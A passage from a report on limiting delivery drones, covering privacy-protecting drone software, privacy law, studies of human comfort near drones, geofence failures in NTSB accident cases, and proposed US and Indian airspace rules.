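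Beck and colleagues ran these tests on a computer board that was not connected to a flight controller, so their version of "use drone lanes" only records violations and cannot correct the drone's course. Privaros also can't check whether the blurring program finds every face, so the host has to choose a program it trusts. An employee can bypass the system by clipping a separate camera to the drone, so Beck and colleagues suggest inspecting drones before they leave the warehouse.

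Policies are also laborious to write. The test board had 29 communicating elements and 69 links between them before anyone installed a ROS application, and each model of drone needs its own list of permitted links. Beck and colleagues propose preparing the lists in advance, so a host only has to choose a policy from a menu.

A more basic problem is that Privaros loads the host's policy only when the drone enters the host's airspace, but the camera can see the garden from 45 metres outside. A drone that passes 30 metres away films the garden without loading the garden owner's policy. The software could instead load the policy as soon as the camera's view touches the boundary, which requires the geometry from the start of this section.

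### Finding the drones that could see you

Privaros protects places whose owners have registered a policy, while Privadome is for individuals, such as someone walking a dog. Privadome assumes that a regulator knows every delivery drone's position, direction and camera type. A person's phone can then check which drones could have them in view, without revealing the person's location.

The phone and the regulator's server do this with secure two-party computation, a method that lets two computers calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. It works as follows:

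1. The server contributes the position and direction of every drone in the city. The phone contributes its own position and a search radius.
2. The two computers jointly compare the phone's position with each drone's, and combine the drone's direction of flight with the direction from the drone to the phone.
3. Only the phone receives the results. It computes the angle between the two directions and lists a nearby drone if that angle is smaller than θ, half of the camera's viewing angle.

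The calculation covers even the drones on the far side of the city. If it stopped early for distant drones, the regulator could tell from the number of messages how many drones were near the phone, which would hint at its location.

With 1,000 drones in the city, a query used 6.59 megabytes and took about 16 seconds over a mobile network. A query every five minutes would use 79 megabytes an hour, roughly half as much as a low-resolution YouTube video. With 10,000 drones, a single query used 65.6 megabytes and took over a minute. Pillai and colleagues say the method needs improvement to work at that scale.

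At 12 metres per second, the parcel drone crosses a circle with a radius of 500 metres in at most 83 seconds, so queries five minutes apart would miss most of the drones that pass.

Pillai and colleagues checked the geometry by placing a person inside or outside the view of a fixed camera, ten times each. The software was right in 19 of the 20 trials. It missed one person just inside the edge of the view, probably because of an error in the phone's position.

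That test used the forward-facing camera that the published formula assumes, but the parcel drone's camera points down. Someone 30 metres to the drone's side is at 90 degrees to its direction of flight, so the formula classes them as out of view even though the downward camera is filming them. Pillai and colleagues describe corrections for cameras on gimbals and for drones with several cameras, but a downward view would need a different test, such as whether the person is within 45 metres.

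After finding a drone, the person can request a signed record of which programs were allowed to receive its images. If the response is unsatisfactory, the person can report the drone to the regulator. Privadome thus supports the view that operators should be accountable for what their drones do. It does not stop a drone from recording anyone, and it does not help children in the playground who have no phone.

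All three prototypes date from 2019 to 2022. The later papers by Shome and colleagues and by Li concern how robots and drones move, not what their software does with images. Amazon says it restricts the use of its drones' images, much as a Privaros policy would, but a signed record would let the residents of Richardson check this.

### What privacy law asks

Two flights can produce identical images even though only one is lawful. Geometry can establish what a camera saw, but under privacy law, whether the recording is lawful also depends on why the operator made it, whether the people in it agreed, how long the images will be kept, and how much privacy those people could reasonably expect.

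The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to images of people who can be identified, directly or indirectly. An operator must collect such data for a specified purpose and may not later use it for an incompatible one. If the parcel company records a garden to find a landing spot and then sells the pictures to a firm that cleans swimming pools, it probably breaks this rule, even though the flight itself broke no rule. In a 2020 American survey that Pillai and colleagues cite, 88 per cent of participants worried that delivery drones would record them and that companies would use the footage for marketing. A Privaros policy can keep images away from a marketing program on the drone, but it cannot keep them from a marketing department that receives them lawfully for another purpose.

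The GDPR also limits retention. An operator may keep identifiable data only for as long as its purpose requires. If the company decides that a landing image is useful for 24 hours, engineers can write

□(Stored → ◇[0,24] Deleted)

with time in hours. As with "endanger", the formula only works once someone has chosen a number. It must also cover every copy, including any on the company's servers, which the drone's software does not control.

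Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific and informed. The customer can give it when ordering, but the stranger with the dog does not consent by walking down the street. The company doesn't always need consent, because it can rely on its "legitimate interests" unless the interests of the people in the pictures outweigh them. Those people's reasonable expectations count in that comparison. Software cannot weigh these interests in flight, but the company can do so beforehand and turn the result into rules. Local processing would strengthen the company's case because it keeps the data to a minimum. Reversible scrambling would help less, since images that someone can restore are still personal data.

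Florida's drone law, section 934.50 of the Florida Statutes, is narrower. It forbids people to use a drone to record private property, or the people on it, only if they intend to conduct surveillance that violates someone's reasonable expectation of privacy without that person's written consent. The law has exceptions for cargo deliveries that comply with federal aviation rules and for images needed to navigate safely. The parcel drone may therefore film a garden during a delivery, even though a neighbour may not use a drone to spy on the people there.

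One part of the Florida law can almost be expressed as geometry. It presumes that people on their own property have a reasonable expectation of privacy if nobody standing lawfully at ground level could see them, even if a drone could. With a detailed three-dimensional map, software could work out which gardens are hidden from the pavement by fences and hedges, and keep the camera off them. This would identify where the presumption applies, but not what the operator intends, and it would be wrong about a garden whose hedge had been cut down since the map was made.

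Software can check written consent if the owner issues it as a signed record, like the digital flight permissions in the previous section. For purpose, it still relies on what the operator declares. A no-look rule forbids the view regardless of consent or purpose, so it is stricter than Florida law for an ordinary delivery. It may still fall short of the GDPR because it does not control the images the drone records elsewhere.

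### How close and how high people want drones to fly

Conduct near people poses a different measurement problem. The stranger outside the customer's house may not mind the camera but may dislike a drone hovering overhead. Researchers study this as proxemics, usually by measuring how close people let a drone come or how near they walk to it.

*Beyond the Plane* (Ribeiro and Macharet, 2025) reviews experiments on how high a drone should fly near a person, with conflicting results. Duncan and Murphy found no significant preference in 2013, and neither did Kunde and colleagues in a later study comparing online and in-person experiments. Yeh and colleagues found that people came closer to a drone at 1.2 metres than to one at 1.8 metres. In an indoor study by Bevins and colleagues, participants preferred a drone between chest and eye level. But Ariyasena and colleagues, and Bretin and colleagues,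 who used virtual drones, found that people preferred them higher, typically at 1.9 to 3 metres or above eye level, depending on the task.

The disagreement may come partly from what the drone was doing. Someone dealing with a drone may want it where they can see it easily, while someone merely sharing a space with it may want it out of the way. Ribeiro and Macharet note that recent studies favour flight above the person in the second case. If that is right, the parcel drone might need one height for the customer and another for the stranger.

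Virtual drones may also give different results from real ones, because they produce no wind and cannot hurt anyone. In *Vocalics in Human-Drone Interaction*, Lieser and Schwanecke (2023) point out that effects such as mental stress arise from a drone's physical presence, which online studies lack.

Ribeiro and Macharet propose a formula for discomfort at any point around a person, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). For the horizontal part, they use an established egg-shaped model in which discomfort extends further in front of a person than behind. The vertical part is new. They took it from an industrial safety standard that limits how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body, on the assumption that people want robots to stay further from the more sensitive parts:

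| Region | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Discomfort value |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 65 | 1.00 |
| Torso | 110 | 0.59 |
| Legs | 130 | 0.50 |
| Hips | 140 | 0.46 |

Each discomfort value is the head's limit divided by the region's. The model blends the values smoothly between heights and sets discomfort to zero at 75 centimetres above the head. It then combines the two parts:

discomfort = √(horizontal value × vertical value)

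before rescaling the result so that the maximum is 1.

For a person 1.75 metres tall, the vertical value is about 0.9 at head height, 0.5 at 2 metres and practically zero at 2.5 metres. The model therefore predicts that a drone hovering at 3 metres, directly above the stranger's head, causes no discomfort. This is hard to believe of a machine with spinning rotors and a parcel. Pressure limits describe what happens when a robot touches someone, but the stranger is more likely to worry about noise, wind or the drone falling.

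The model also doesn't help with the distances in the running example. The discomfort it calculates is already almost zero at 10 metres to the side, so it can't show whether 10 metres is better than 15. Ribeiro and Macharet have not yet tested the model on people but plan to. For now, it shows how a planner could use data on comfort but doesn't provide that data.

### Noise, context and culture

People also judge a drone by its sound. Lieser and Schwanecke cite five studies in which rotor noise made interaction with a drone worse. In another experiment, playing birdsong or rain sounds through a loudspeaker made the experience more pleasant but also made the drone seem louder.

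Rotor noise can also be useful. Some visually impaired people can follow the sound of a drone that guides them. Lieser and Schwanecke tested whether the noise could also convey a message. They had a tiny drone "nod" by moving up and down and "shake its head" by turning from side to side. For half of the 192 participants in their online study, the head-shake included a rapid wobble that people could hear but hardly see. In that group, 67 per cent matched both sounds to the right videos, compared with 46 per cent in the other group.

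The study measured recognition rather than comfort, but it is relevant to any noise rule. A quieter drone disturbs fewer people but gives people in the gardens less warning that a camera is overhead. A noise limit would therefore support the rule against nuisance but might undermine the one on privacy.

People may welcome a nearby drone that helps them. In *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (Zhang, Wang and Hoggenmüller, 2026), 18 people aged 20 to 34 experienced a virtual-reality scene of a busy road without a crossing. They felt safer and found the task less demanding with a drone showing them when to cross than with no help. No condition included a drone that stayed nearby without helping, so the study can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the drone's presence. Still, it suggests that a stranger's view of a hovering drone would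 depend on the drone's purpose.

Culture may matter too. Lieser and Schwanecke describe nodding and head-shaking as signals in Western civilisations, but in Bulgaria a nod traditionally means no. Ribeiro and Macharet's model predicts discomfort using only a person's height, position and direction, so it doesn't account for which country they are in, or whether they have ordered a parcel or fear drones.

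### Can an average preference justify a fixed limit?

The average preferred distance is a poor basis for a limit because about half of people may want more space. Suppose a good experiment with real drones found that people want a hovering drone to stay 4 metres away on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and that their preferences are normally distributed. A limit of 4 metres would satisfy only half of them. Satisfying 95 per cent would take about 6.5 metres, and 99 per cent about 7.5.

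A small experiment can estimate the average preference fairly well, but not the preferences of the most sensitive 1 per cent. A sample of 18 participants would probably include nobody from that group. People who dislike drones may also be less likely to volunteer. A regulator who wanted a strict limit would need much larger studies, and would still have to decide what share of the public could reasonably be left uncomfortable.

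Comfort is also a poor guide to privacy. Shome and colleagues cite research in which people were more comfortable around robots than around cameras alone, and exposed themselves to privacy violations more willingly. A stranger may let a friendly-looking drone come close without realising what it records, which would be a good result in an experiment that measures comfort.

Average preferences are better suited to soft constraints. The planner could penalise each second of hovering near the stranger, with a lower penalty for the customer, who expects the drone. If the estimate is slightly wrong, the drone is a little too slow or too close, and the company can adjust the penalty after complaints. The drawback of this flexibility is that the company benefits from setting the penalty too low.

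A hard limit needs a reason that doesn't depend on the average person's taste. The 10-metre rule could be based on the risk of injury, and a ban on transmitting images of the playground on the children's right to privacy, even if most passers-by would not object to a closer drone or to the transmission. Experiments can then help to choose the number. They might show, for example, that 10 metres is enough to prevent injury but still makes many people uneasy, in which case the drone should keep further away when it can.

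## Do built-in limits hold in real flight?

A well-justified limit can still fail to stop a drone. The guarantees for blocking come from proofs, simulations and flights in netted cages, so most evidence about ordinary flights has to come from consumer drones. DJI, which has about 70 per cent of the world market according to NBC San Diego, replaced its blocks in the United States with warnings on 13 January 2025. If the blocks had been preventing many violations, violations should have risen afterwards.

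### Sightings near airports

The FAA's collection of drone sightings from pilots, the public and police is the closest thing to an official count of violations. The FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports* reports more than 100 sightings a month. In the table below, the first-quarter figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Drone Industry Review (2025), a trade site, and the others come from Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*.

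| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 327 | 411 | 320 |
| April to June | | 617 | 601 |

First-quarter sightings rose by 26 per cent in 2025, as one would expect if the blocks had been working. A year later they were back below the 2024 level, although more pilots had had time to install the update. The spring figures hardly changed. (The near-doubling in Magill's title is mostly seasonal, since people fly more in warm weather.)

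The lack of a lasting rise in sightings is weak evidence that the blocks made no difference. A sighting is not a confirmed violation, because a pilot may mistake a bird for a drone, and a real drone may have permission to be there. The change also had no single starting date, because owners had to connect their flight app to the internet and accept the update, as PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* explains.

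Reporting changed at the same time. According to Newsday (2026), suspected drone activity surged around an airport on Long Island in late 2024. The county gave the sheriff's office detection equipment, and the office increased its monitoring in January 2025, the same month DJI removed its blocks. More monitoring can produce more reports even if nobody flies differently. The number of drones also changes, and the American ban on new foreign models in December 2025 may have held down the figures for 2026.

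Above all, there is no control group. A better test would compare updated and non-updated DJI drones near the same airports in early 2025, but a witness on the ground can't tell which software a drone is running.

The effect of introducing the blocks is even harder to assess. DJI created its first zones in 2013, when consumer drones were still a novelty, so there is hardly any earlier period to compare. Drone incidents continued after the blocks were introduced. Jackman and Hooper, on a University of Reading research blog, cite an analysis that found more than 6,000 reported to British police in 2021, when DJI's British blocks were still in place. These incidents can include smuggling into prisons and nuisance to neighbours, which an airport geofence would not prevent, and Jackman and Hooper note that the true scale of illicit flying is hard to establish.

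The U.S. Forest Service documented 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined, according to *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year* (2026). Two fires near Los Angeles in January accounted for 184 of the 218. NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025) reports that the FBI's count there was well into double digits within a few days of 7 January, so at least some of these flights took place before DJI removed its blocks. The other 34 sightings are still nearly twice the earlier average of 18 a year. The increase could reflect the missing blocks, more drones, more fires near towns, or more people looking for drones after the collision in Los Angeles.

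The most direct evidence that blocks stop people is still the account by the former counter-drone officer, who saw dozens of cases of pilots restarting drones that would not take off. This is only one person's account, and it doesn't show how many of those pilots would have heeded a warning.

### The Los Angeles collision

Four days before DJI's change, one of its drones hit a firefighting plane. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the pilot launched the drone from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica on 9 January and flew it towards the Palisades Fire to look at the damage. He lost sight of it, and after flying at least 2,500 metres it hit the plane, a Super Scooper, and made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing.

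The two crew members landed safely. All firefighting flights stopped for 30 minutes, NBC San Diego reports, and the plane was out of service for four days. A judge later sentenced the drone pilot to two weeks in prison and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025).

The FAA had banned drones from the area, but it is less clear whether DJI's geofence should have stopped this one. The pilot's lawyers told NBC Los Angeles that he had relied on the geofence and that it had failed, but Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* uses the collision to illustrate the danger of a "non-geofenced" drone.

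The dates support the lawyers on one point. AIN (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro, and DJI's old American system was still running on 9 January. DJI says it had covered the fires with a zone that users could unlock themselves. Such zones limited flight by default, so a drone with current data should have stopped at the edge until its pilot unlocked the zone.

A geofence therefore probably applied in principle. Why it didn't stop the drone is unknown. The data may never have reached the drone, DJI's boundary may have differed from the FAA's, the pilot may have unlocked the zone, or the software may have failed. The pilot pleaded guilty, so no trial tested his lawyers' claim. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, left the case to the FBI and does not plan to publish a report, according to RecallCheck's copy of the accident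 record, *Bombardier Inc., Canadair CL-215-6B11*.

The collision happened before DJI removed its blocks, although news coverage that week linked the two. If anything, the collision is evidence against the weaker kind of block that DJI had chosen for wildfires.

### The pilots who get caught

The Los Angeles pilot's lawyer told the court that the pilot wanted to see whether a friend's house had burned down. Others enter forbidden airspace for similarly ordinary reasons. Skores (2026), in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, reports that prosecutors charged a 26-year-old Texan with flying a DJI Mavic 3 in restricted airspace in Houston on 11 June 2026, the opening day of the football World Cup. He was trying to film a church. If his drone had DJI's 2025 update, the app could have warned him but would not have stopped him. The 2025 Long Island incident reports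 that Newsday obtained also include property photographers and recreational pilots.

None of these people seems to have intended harm, which fits Schulman's argument that blocks matter most for pilots who are careless or don't know the rules. But such pilots are easier to catch than people who try to hide, so court cases and incident reports probably overstate their share. Seizures at a World Cup have the same weakness as sightings near airports, because police with more detectors will find more drones. Blocks offer little protection against determined users, who have removed manufacturers' limits from their drones.

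### A restriction that never reached the drone

A collision near New York in 2017 has a much fuller public record. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, a recreational pilot in Brooklyn flew his DJI Phantom 4 about two and a half miles out over the water on the evening of 21 September. Two temporary restrictions, one for the United Nations General Assembly and one for a presidential visit, banned drones there. He didn't know about either restriction and relied on DJI's app to check whether he could fly, but the app gave no warning.

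It could not have done so, because DJI had switched off the temporary restrictions for everyone without telling its users. It did this after many complaints about a fault that, from August, prevented some authorised users from unlocking zones around those restrictions. DJI restored the restrictions in October. Even if they had been on, the pilot would have had to connect his tablet to the internet while the restrictions were in force, and the tablet had no mobile connection.

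The presidential restriction also shows why a drone has to check boundaries throughout the flight. The forbidden circle had a radius of 30 nautical miles. The pilot took off 30.35 miles from its centre, so a check at take-off would have found no violation, but the collision happened beside an island 29.22 miles from the centre.

Authorities can publish restrictions faster. The Interior Department's *As Wildfire Season Continues to Heat up, Interior Partners with Industry* describes a prototype, built before the 2017 fire season, that gave drone companies wildfire boundaries in near real time. This shortens only the first part of the delay, because the data must still get from the company to each drone.

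Just over a minute before the collision, the pilot pressed the return-to-home button. The drone turned and flew back at roughly 300 feet. After 36 seconds, a battery warning indicated it had only enough charge to fly straight home. It then stopped sending data for about nine seconds near the limit of its radio range. The data resumed just before the drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter, which landed safely with a dented rotor blade. The pilot had lost contact but assumed the drone would return as programmed. After half an hour, he concluded it had crashed into the water.

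The NTSB attributed the collision to the pilot's decision to fly out of sight and his incomplete knowledge of the rules. It found no relevant fault in the drone, which had "operated as expected at all times". Many drones return home by default when something goes wrong, but here that response brought the drone into a helicopter's path.

The parcel drone could have the same problem. Suppose its link fails and a new restriction then appears between it and the distribution centre. It can't download the restriction, so it will fly home through the forbidden zone. It could land immediately instead, but it might be over the playground. A safer drone would store several landing sites before take-off and use its own sensors to choose among them, though those sites could also become unsuitable during the flight.

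### A drone that could not go home

A geofence can fail because of a wrong position, such as the one produced by Ramos Silva and Burke's warm barometer, or a wrong map, such as DJI's old airport zones. DJI allowed for position and control errors by surrounding each forbidden zone with a buffer about 66 feet (20 metres) wide. A drone approaching the buffer slowed down and stopped at its outer edge.

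Another NTSB *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a May 2021 injury in Georgia to which this buffer contributed. A pilot was showing a DJI Matrice 300 to a sheriff's office beside a prison. He didn't know the prison had a no-fly zone and took off from inside its buffer. The software recorded this spot as the drone's home point. After about seven minutes, he found the drone unresponsive and pressed return-to-home.

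The drone flew back to the edge of the buffer, 56 feet from the home point, and went no further. It could not land there because vehicles were below, so it hovered about 7 feet above the ground. In return-to-home mode, it did not respond to the manual controls. The pilot left that mode four times but switched it back on within seconds each time. He then grabbed the landing gear and tried to pull the drone clear while it pushed back to hold its position. When he tried to remove the batteries, a propeller struck his right hand and damaged tendons and nerves.

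The NTSB gave his decision to hold the drone as the probable cause and noted that he could have landed it manually. Still, the return function required the drone to reach a point that the geofence put off limits, and neither safety function would have caused this situation alone.

The accident is also a small piece of evidence for blocking. The app displayed a restricted-zone warning when the drone stopped. The pilot said he never saw a notification during the flight, but the block still kept the drone out of the zone.

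PX4's development version would prevent this problem by not letting the motors start when the drone is on the wrong side of a boundary. But a check at take-off is not enough if zones can change in flight. If a temporary restriction closes the airspace around the parcel drone's distribution centre, every fallback that ends there becomes unavailable, so the software should recheck the fallback destinations whenever the map changes.

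### Looking for failures before the flight

Testing each component alone would not have revealed the problem in Georgia, because the geofence and the return function both did what their designers intended. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems at the design stage. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly a jet into formation with another aircraft. A barrier filter would correct the network's commands to prevent a collision and keep the jet inside a geofence, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

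The analysis starts with the losses that the designers want to prevent, such as injury, damage or the consequences of entering prohibited airspace. It then lists the hazards that could lead to them, such as leaving the permitted airspace. Next, the analysts draw a diagram of every controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. For each command or piece of feedback, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to the parcel drone's "brake" command near the helipad, these would be:

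| How the command is unsafe | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Sent when it should not be | The drone stops over a garden although no boundary is near |
| Not sent when it should be | The drone flies into the helipad zone |
| Sent too early or too late | Braking starts 20 metres from the zone instead of 27, and the drone crosses the edge |
| Lasts too long or not long enough | The drone stops braking while it is still moving towards the zone |

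The analysts then look for possible causes of each unsafe command and write requirements to prevent them. For example, a slow sensor or an overloaded computer might make a command late.

Several of the results match the accidents above. Hobbs and colleagues found that, before the test began, the software had to check that the aircraft was far enough inside the geofence for the filter to keep it there. They also recorded a previously unstated assumption that the geofence would change in flight only while the safety pilot was flying. A drone with nobody on board needs another rule for such changes, since a new boundary may appear in front of it or around it when it is too late to stop.

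They also listed 14 "common cause scenarios", conditions that could contribute to one or more hazards. Loss of satellite positioning contributes to three hazards: coming too close to another aircraft or the ground, leaving the permitted airspace, and failing to carry out the planned operation. Loss of data communication contributes to the same three and to the loss of recorded data. Two protections that look independent may therefore fail together if both need the same position signal.

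The analysis examined a design on paper, so it gives no failure rates, and it can find only problems the analysts think to look for. It also relies heavily on the safety pilot. If the filter fails, it sends an error signal and control passes automatically to the human. For other failures, the requirement is often just to "follow a contingency plan", and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that writing those plans is a substantial task. The parcel drone has nobody to take over, so writing them would be most of the work.

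### Lawful flights that a limit stops

A limit also fails when it stops a flight that has permission. During the August 2017 fault, people with authorisation could not unlock the zones. DJI prioritised restoring their access over keeping the temporary restrictions in place because, according to the NTSB, it wanted to enable disaster recovery, firefighting and air-show flights.

DJI's practical objection to its own blocks was that unlocking could be slow even when it worked. Its 2025 statement, reprinted in The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025), gives no figures for the delays, and the company had an interest in defending its decision. The problem is credible, though, because any system that requires a second approval will sometimes delay people who already have the first.

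The FAA's sighting counts don't include flights by fire crews or careless pilots that a block prevented. They therefore measure neither the main harm of blocks nor their main benefit.

Buffers that allow for position error also block lawful flights. Around a square prison site 200 metres on each side, a 20-metre buffer closes about 17,000 square metres of legal airspace, adding 43 per cent to the 40,000 already off limits. The home point in Georgia was in such a buffer. A narrower buffer would close less airspace but let more drones stray across the real boundary.

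Hobbs and colleagues recommend that designers set acceptable rates for missed dangers and false alarms, because no system is perfect. Suppose 1,000 drones a month reach the edge of a blocked zone, and 950 of them have permission to enter. If the block stops 80 per cent of the 50 unauthorised drones, it prevents 40 violations. If unlocking fails for 2 per cent of the authorised drones, the block also stops 19 lawful flights. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, it stops 95 lawful flights, more than twice the number of violations it prevents.

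These totals don't show whether the block is worthwhile, because one of the violations might have brought down a plane and one of the lawful flights might have found a missing child. In Los Angeles, an intruding drone halted emergency services' aircraft for half an hour, but a block that was slow to unlock could have grounded their own drones for longer.

The unlocking system therefore needs to be tested as thoroughly as the geofence, including without an internet connection. If the parcel drone has clearance to cross the edge of the helipad zone, it should carry a signed copy of that clearance from take-off. Otherwise, if it loses its link, it could stop at the boundary of a zone it is allowed to enter and hover there while its battery runs down.

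## Who sets the limits, and who answers for them?

Before anyone can sign a clearance for the helipad zone, someone must have drawn the zone. Six parties could set such a limit:

| Possible author | What it knows best | Whom it answers to | How someone can correct its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Which risks and intrusions the public will accept | Voters, and courts on constitutional questions | It passes another law |
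| Aviation authority | Air traffic and the causes of accidents | The government, the legislature and the courts | It amends the rule or map, usually after public comment |
| Manufacturer | How the drone brakes, senses and fails | Customers, shareholders and product regulators | It issues an update, which owners must install |
| Operator | The purpose and route of each flight | Customers, the authority and the courts | It changes the settings before the next flight |
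| Property owner | What is on the site and when it is vulnerable | Mostly itself | Neighbours or the authority object |
| Bystander | What the flights are like from below | Nobody, as a rule | An authority or court weighs the complaint against other interests |

The operator knows the most about a flight and can fix a mistake fastest, but also gains the most from a lenient limit. A legislature has the best claim to speak for everyone, but may take years to correct an error.

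The no-fly zones over Walt Disney World and Disneyland exist because the US Congress required them in 2003. *An FAA Database Update Drops Disney's Post-9/11 No-Fly Zone* (Asiaten and Sullivan Kilroy, 2026) describes the Florida zone as a circle with a radius of three nautical miles. It covers the Magic Kingdom and most of EPCOT, but not the resort's other two theme parks. Since a statute requires the zone, the FAA can't simply drop it.

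But on 10 November 2026, both zones disappeared from the FAA's public list of active restrictions for several hours. A Disney news site noticed, and the FAA issued replacement notices with updated wording. The statute had not changed, but a drone that relied on that list during those hours would have had no record of either zone.

American towns have little say over where drones fly. State and local governments may not regulate aviation safety or the efficient use of airspace, although they can pass other laws that affect drones, such as Florida's privacy law. The suburb in the running example therefore can't ban drones from flying over its gardens, and its residents have to persuade a national agency to do so.

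National Law Review's *States Challenge FAA's Nationwide Environmental Review for Drone Package Delivery* (2026) reports that fifteen states and a Texas county sued in September over the FAA's environmental review of drone deliveries. They had argued in earlier comments that a nationwide average hides local effects. They may also argue that the FAA should look more closely at how flights cluster and how long drones hover. The complaint is similar to the one in Richardson, where no single flight was the problem. If the states win, the court can set the review aside, but it won't write a noise limit for the drones. The FAA may keep relying on the review while the case proceeds.

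### The American proposal for fixed sites

Owners of important sites may soon have a formal way to request a no-fly zone. In 2016 Congress gave the FAA 180 days to create a process for these requests. Congress later set two more deadlines, and the FAA missed all three, according to a National Law Review guide (2026). The FAA published its proposal, known as Part 74, on 6 May 2026, more than nine years after the first deadline.

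The FAA's proposed rule, *Designation-Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity to a Fixed Site Facility* (2026), would let the owner or operator of a permanent facility in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors apply for drone flight restrictions. According to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026), the site must contain something vulnerable to drones and already have physical security, and damage to it must have a "debilitating" effect on a whole region or the nation. Each sector also has its own criteria. A stadium or similar venue needs 2.5 million visitors a year, and a hospital must be a top-level trauma centre with a helipad. An ordinary school or a row of gardens would not qualify.

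There are two types of restriction:

| | Standard | Special |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Eligible sites that show a safety or security need | Federal security and military sites, and other eligible sites that the FAA or a security agency sponsors, where there is a credible threat |
| Who may enter | Public bodies and certified operators that broadcast Remote ID, notify the site and cross as quickly as practicable | Anyone with permission from both the responsible agency and the FAA |
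| Can the site refuse entry? | No | The responsible agency can |
| Penalties | Usually civil | Civil or criminal |

Both types must lie within the applicant's property lines and normally reach no higher than 400 feet. Suppose the hospital in the running example qualifies and owns a square site 300 metres on each side, with the helipad in the middle. Its restriction would cover only about 11 per cent of the example's 500-metre circle. A standard restriction would mostly keep out hobbyists, and the parcel drone could enter even that part if its operator was certified and met the conditions.

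The FAA lists surveillance among the dangers to refineries and power stations, but a flight restriction that ends at the property line still allows drones to watch the site from outside.

The FAA calls the restriction a "virtual no trespassing sign". It would not physically stop a drone or give the site's owner any new right to jam one or shoot it down. Manufacturers could load the public database of restrictions into their geofences, but the proposal doesn't require them to. In this report's terms, the FAA would supply part of the specification and leave enforcement in flight to others.

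Applicants would at least need a receiver to monitor Remote ID signals at each site. The FAA estimates that an example system would cost $2,800, plus $1,000 a year to run, on top of $5,000 to $10,000 for the application. Over a five-year term, a site would pay roughly $13,000 to $18,000 in total.

The FAA accepts that a legal restriction may not deter people who ignore the rules or mean harm, but it believes that most drone operators near such sites don't realise the risk and would stay away if they knew. This is plausible and fits the court cases from Los Angeles and Houston, but the agency has no data on how much the restrictions would reduce the danger.

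The FAA expects about 9,159 applications in five years, from among some 125,000 sites that might be eligible. That is about seven per working day, and each application that passes the first review needs a public comment period of at least 30 days. The agency already expects to send many letters explaining delays.

An applicant that the FAA refuses can correct its application or petition for reconsideration within 30 days. But the reconsideration procedure does not cover a drone operator who objects to an approval. That operator can comment before the decision, and the FAA can cancel a restriction later if the reasons for it no longer hold. Every restriction also expires after five years unless the owner renews it, which is a sensible safeguard against keeping zones that are no longer needed.

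In its comments on the FAA's proposal, the American ports' association asked for greater authority to restrict drones, as The Maritime Executive's *Ports Call for More Authority to Restrict Drones* reports. The FAA extended the comment period to 5 August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Proposes No-Fly Zones for Drones Near Key Facilities* (2026). It had not issued a final rule by early December.

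### From the pilot to the organisation

Part 74 would govern where some drones may fly. A second American proposal, Part 108, concerns who is responsible for drones when nobody on the ground can see them. The FAA published it in August 2025 as *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. American delivery companies now fly under exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft. Part 108 would create one set of rules to replace what DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a patchwork of waivers and exemptions.

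The main change would be to move responsibility from an individual pilot to an organisation with an FAA permit or certificate. The organisation would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, who would need security vetting. It would also need a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, a reliable command link, a maintenance programme, and emergency procedures. This suits the parcel drone much better than a rule written for someone holding a controller.

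When a company sets the limits for a whole fleet, the mistakes that matter most are the ones every drone shares. A pilot who misreads a map makes one bad flight, but if a company loads a map that gives the helipad zone a radius of 50 metres instead of 500, every drone on the route may cross the zone until somebody notices. The company can correct the whole fleet with one update, but only if it has a way of finding out about the error.

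AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's association, explains that a companion proposal, Part 146, would certify the companies that run automated data services for these flights. One of their tasks would be conformance monitoring. The service compares the drone's reported position with the airspace and times the operator declared for the flight, and raises an alert if the drone strays.

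A drone could follow its declared route perfectly and still break the law if its helipad map was wrong and the route crossed the zone. To catch that, the service would have to check the plan against accurate official zone data before take-off. Monitoring from the ground also relies on the drone's own software to bring it back, so it can't replace a geofence or barrier filter on board.

*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House was still reviewing the final version of Part 108 as of 3 December 2026, four days before the statutory deadline. The final text may therefore differ from the proposal.

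### India's "no permission, no take-off"

American rules generally allow a drone to fly unless a restriction applies. India tried the opposite default with a scheme called "no permission, no take-off". In the design International Airport Review describes, owners registered themselves, their pilots and their drones once on a government platform called Digital Sky. They then had to request permission through an app for every flight, except with the lightest drones, and an automated process would instantly grant or refuse it.

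The permission worked like a ticket:

1. The operator requested an area and a time.
2. If the platform approved, it issued a "permission artefact", a digitally signed file containing those limits.
3. The drone checked the file and would not start its motors without a valid one.
4. The drone kept a signed log of the flight, which others could compare with the permission.

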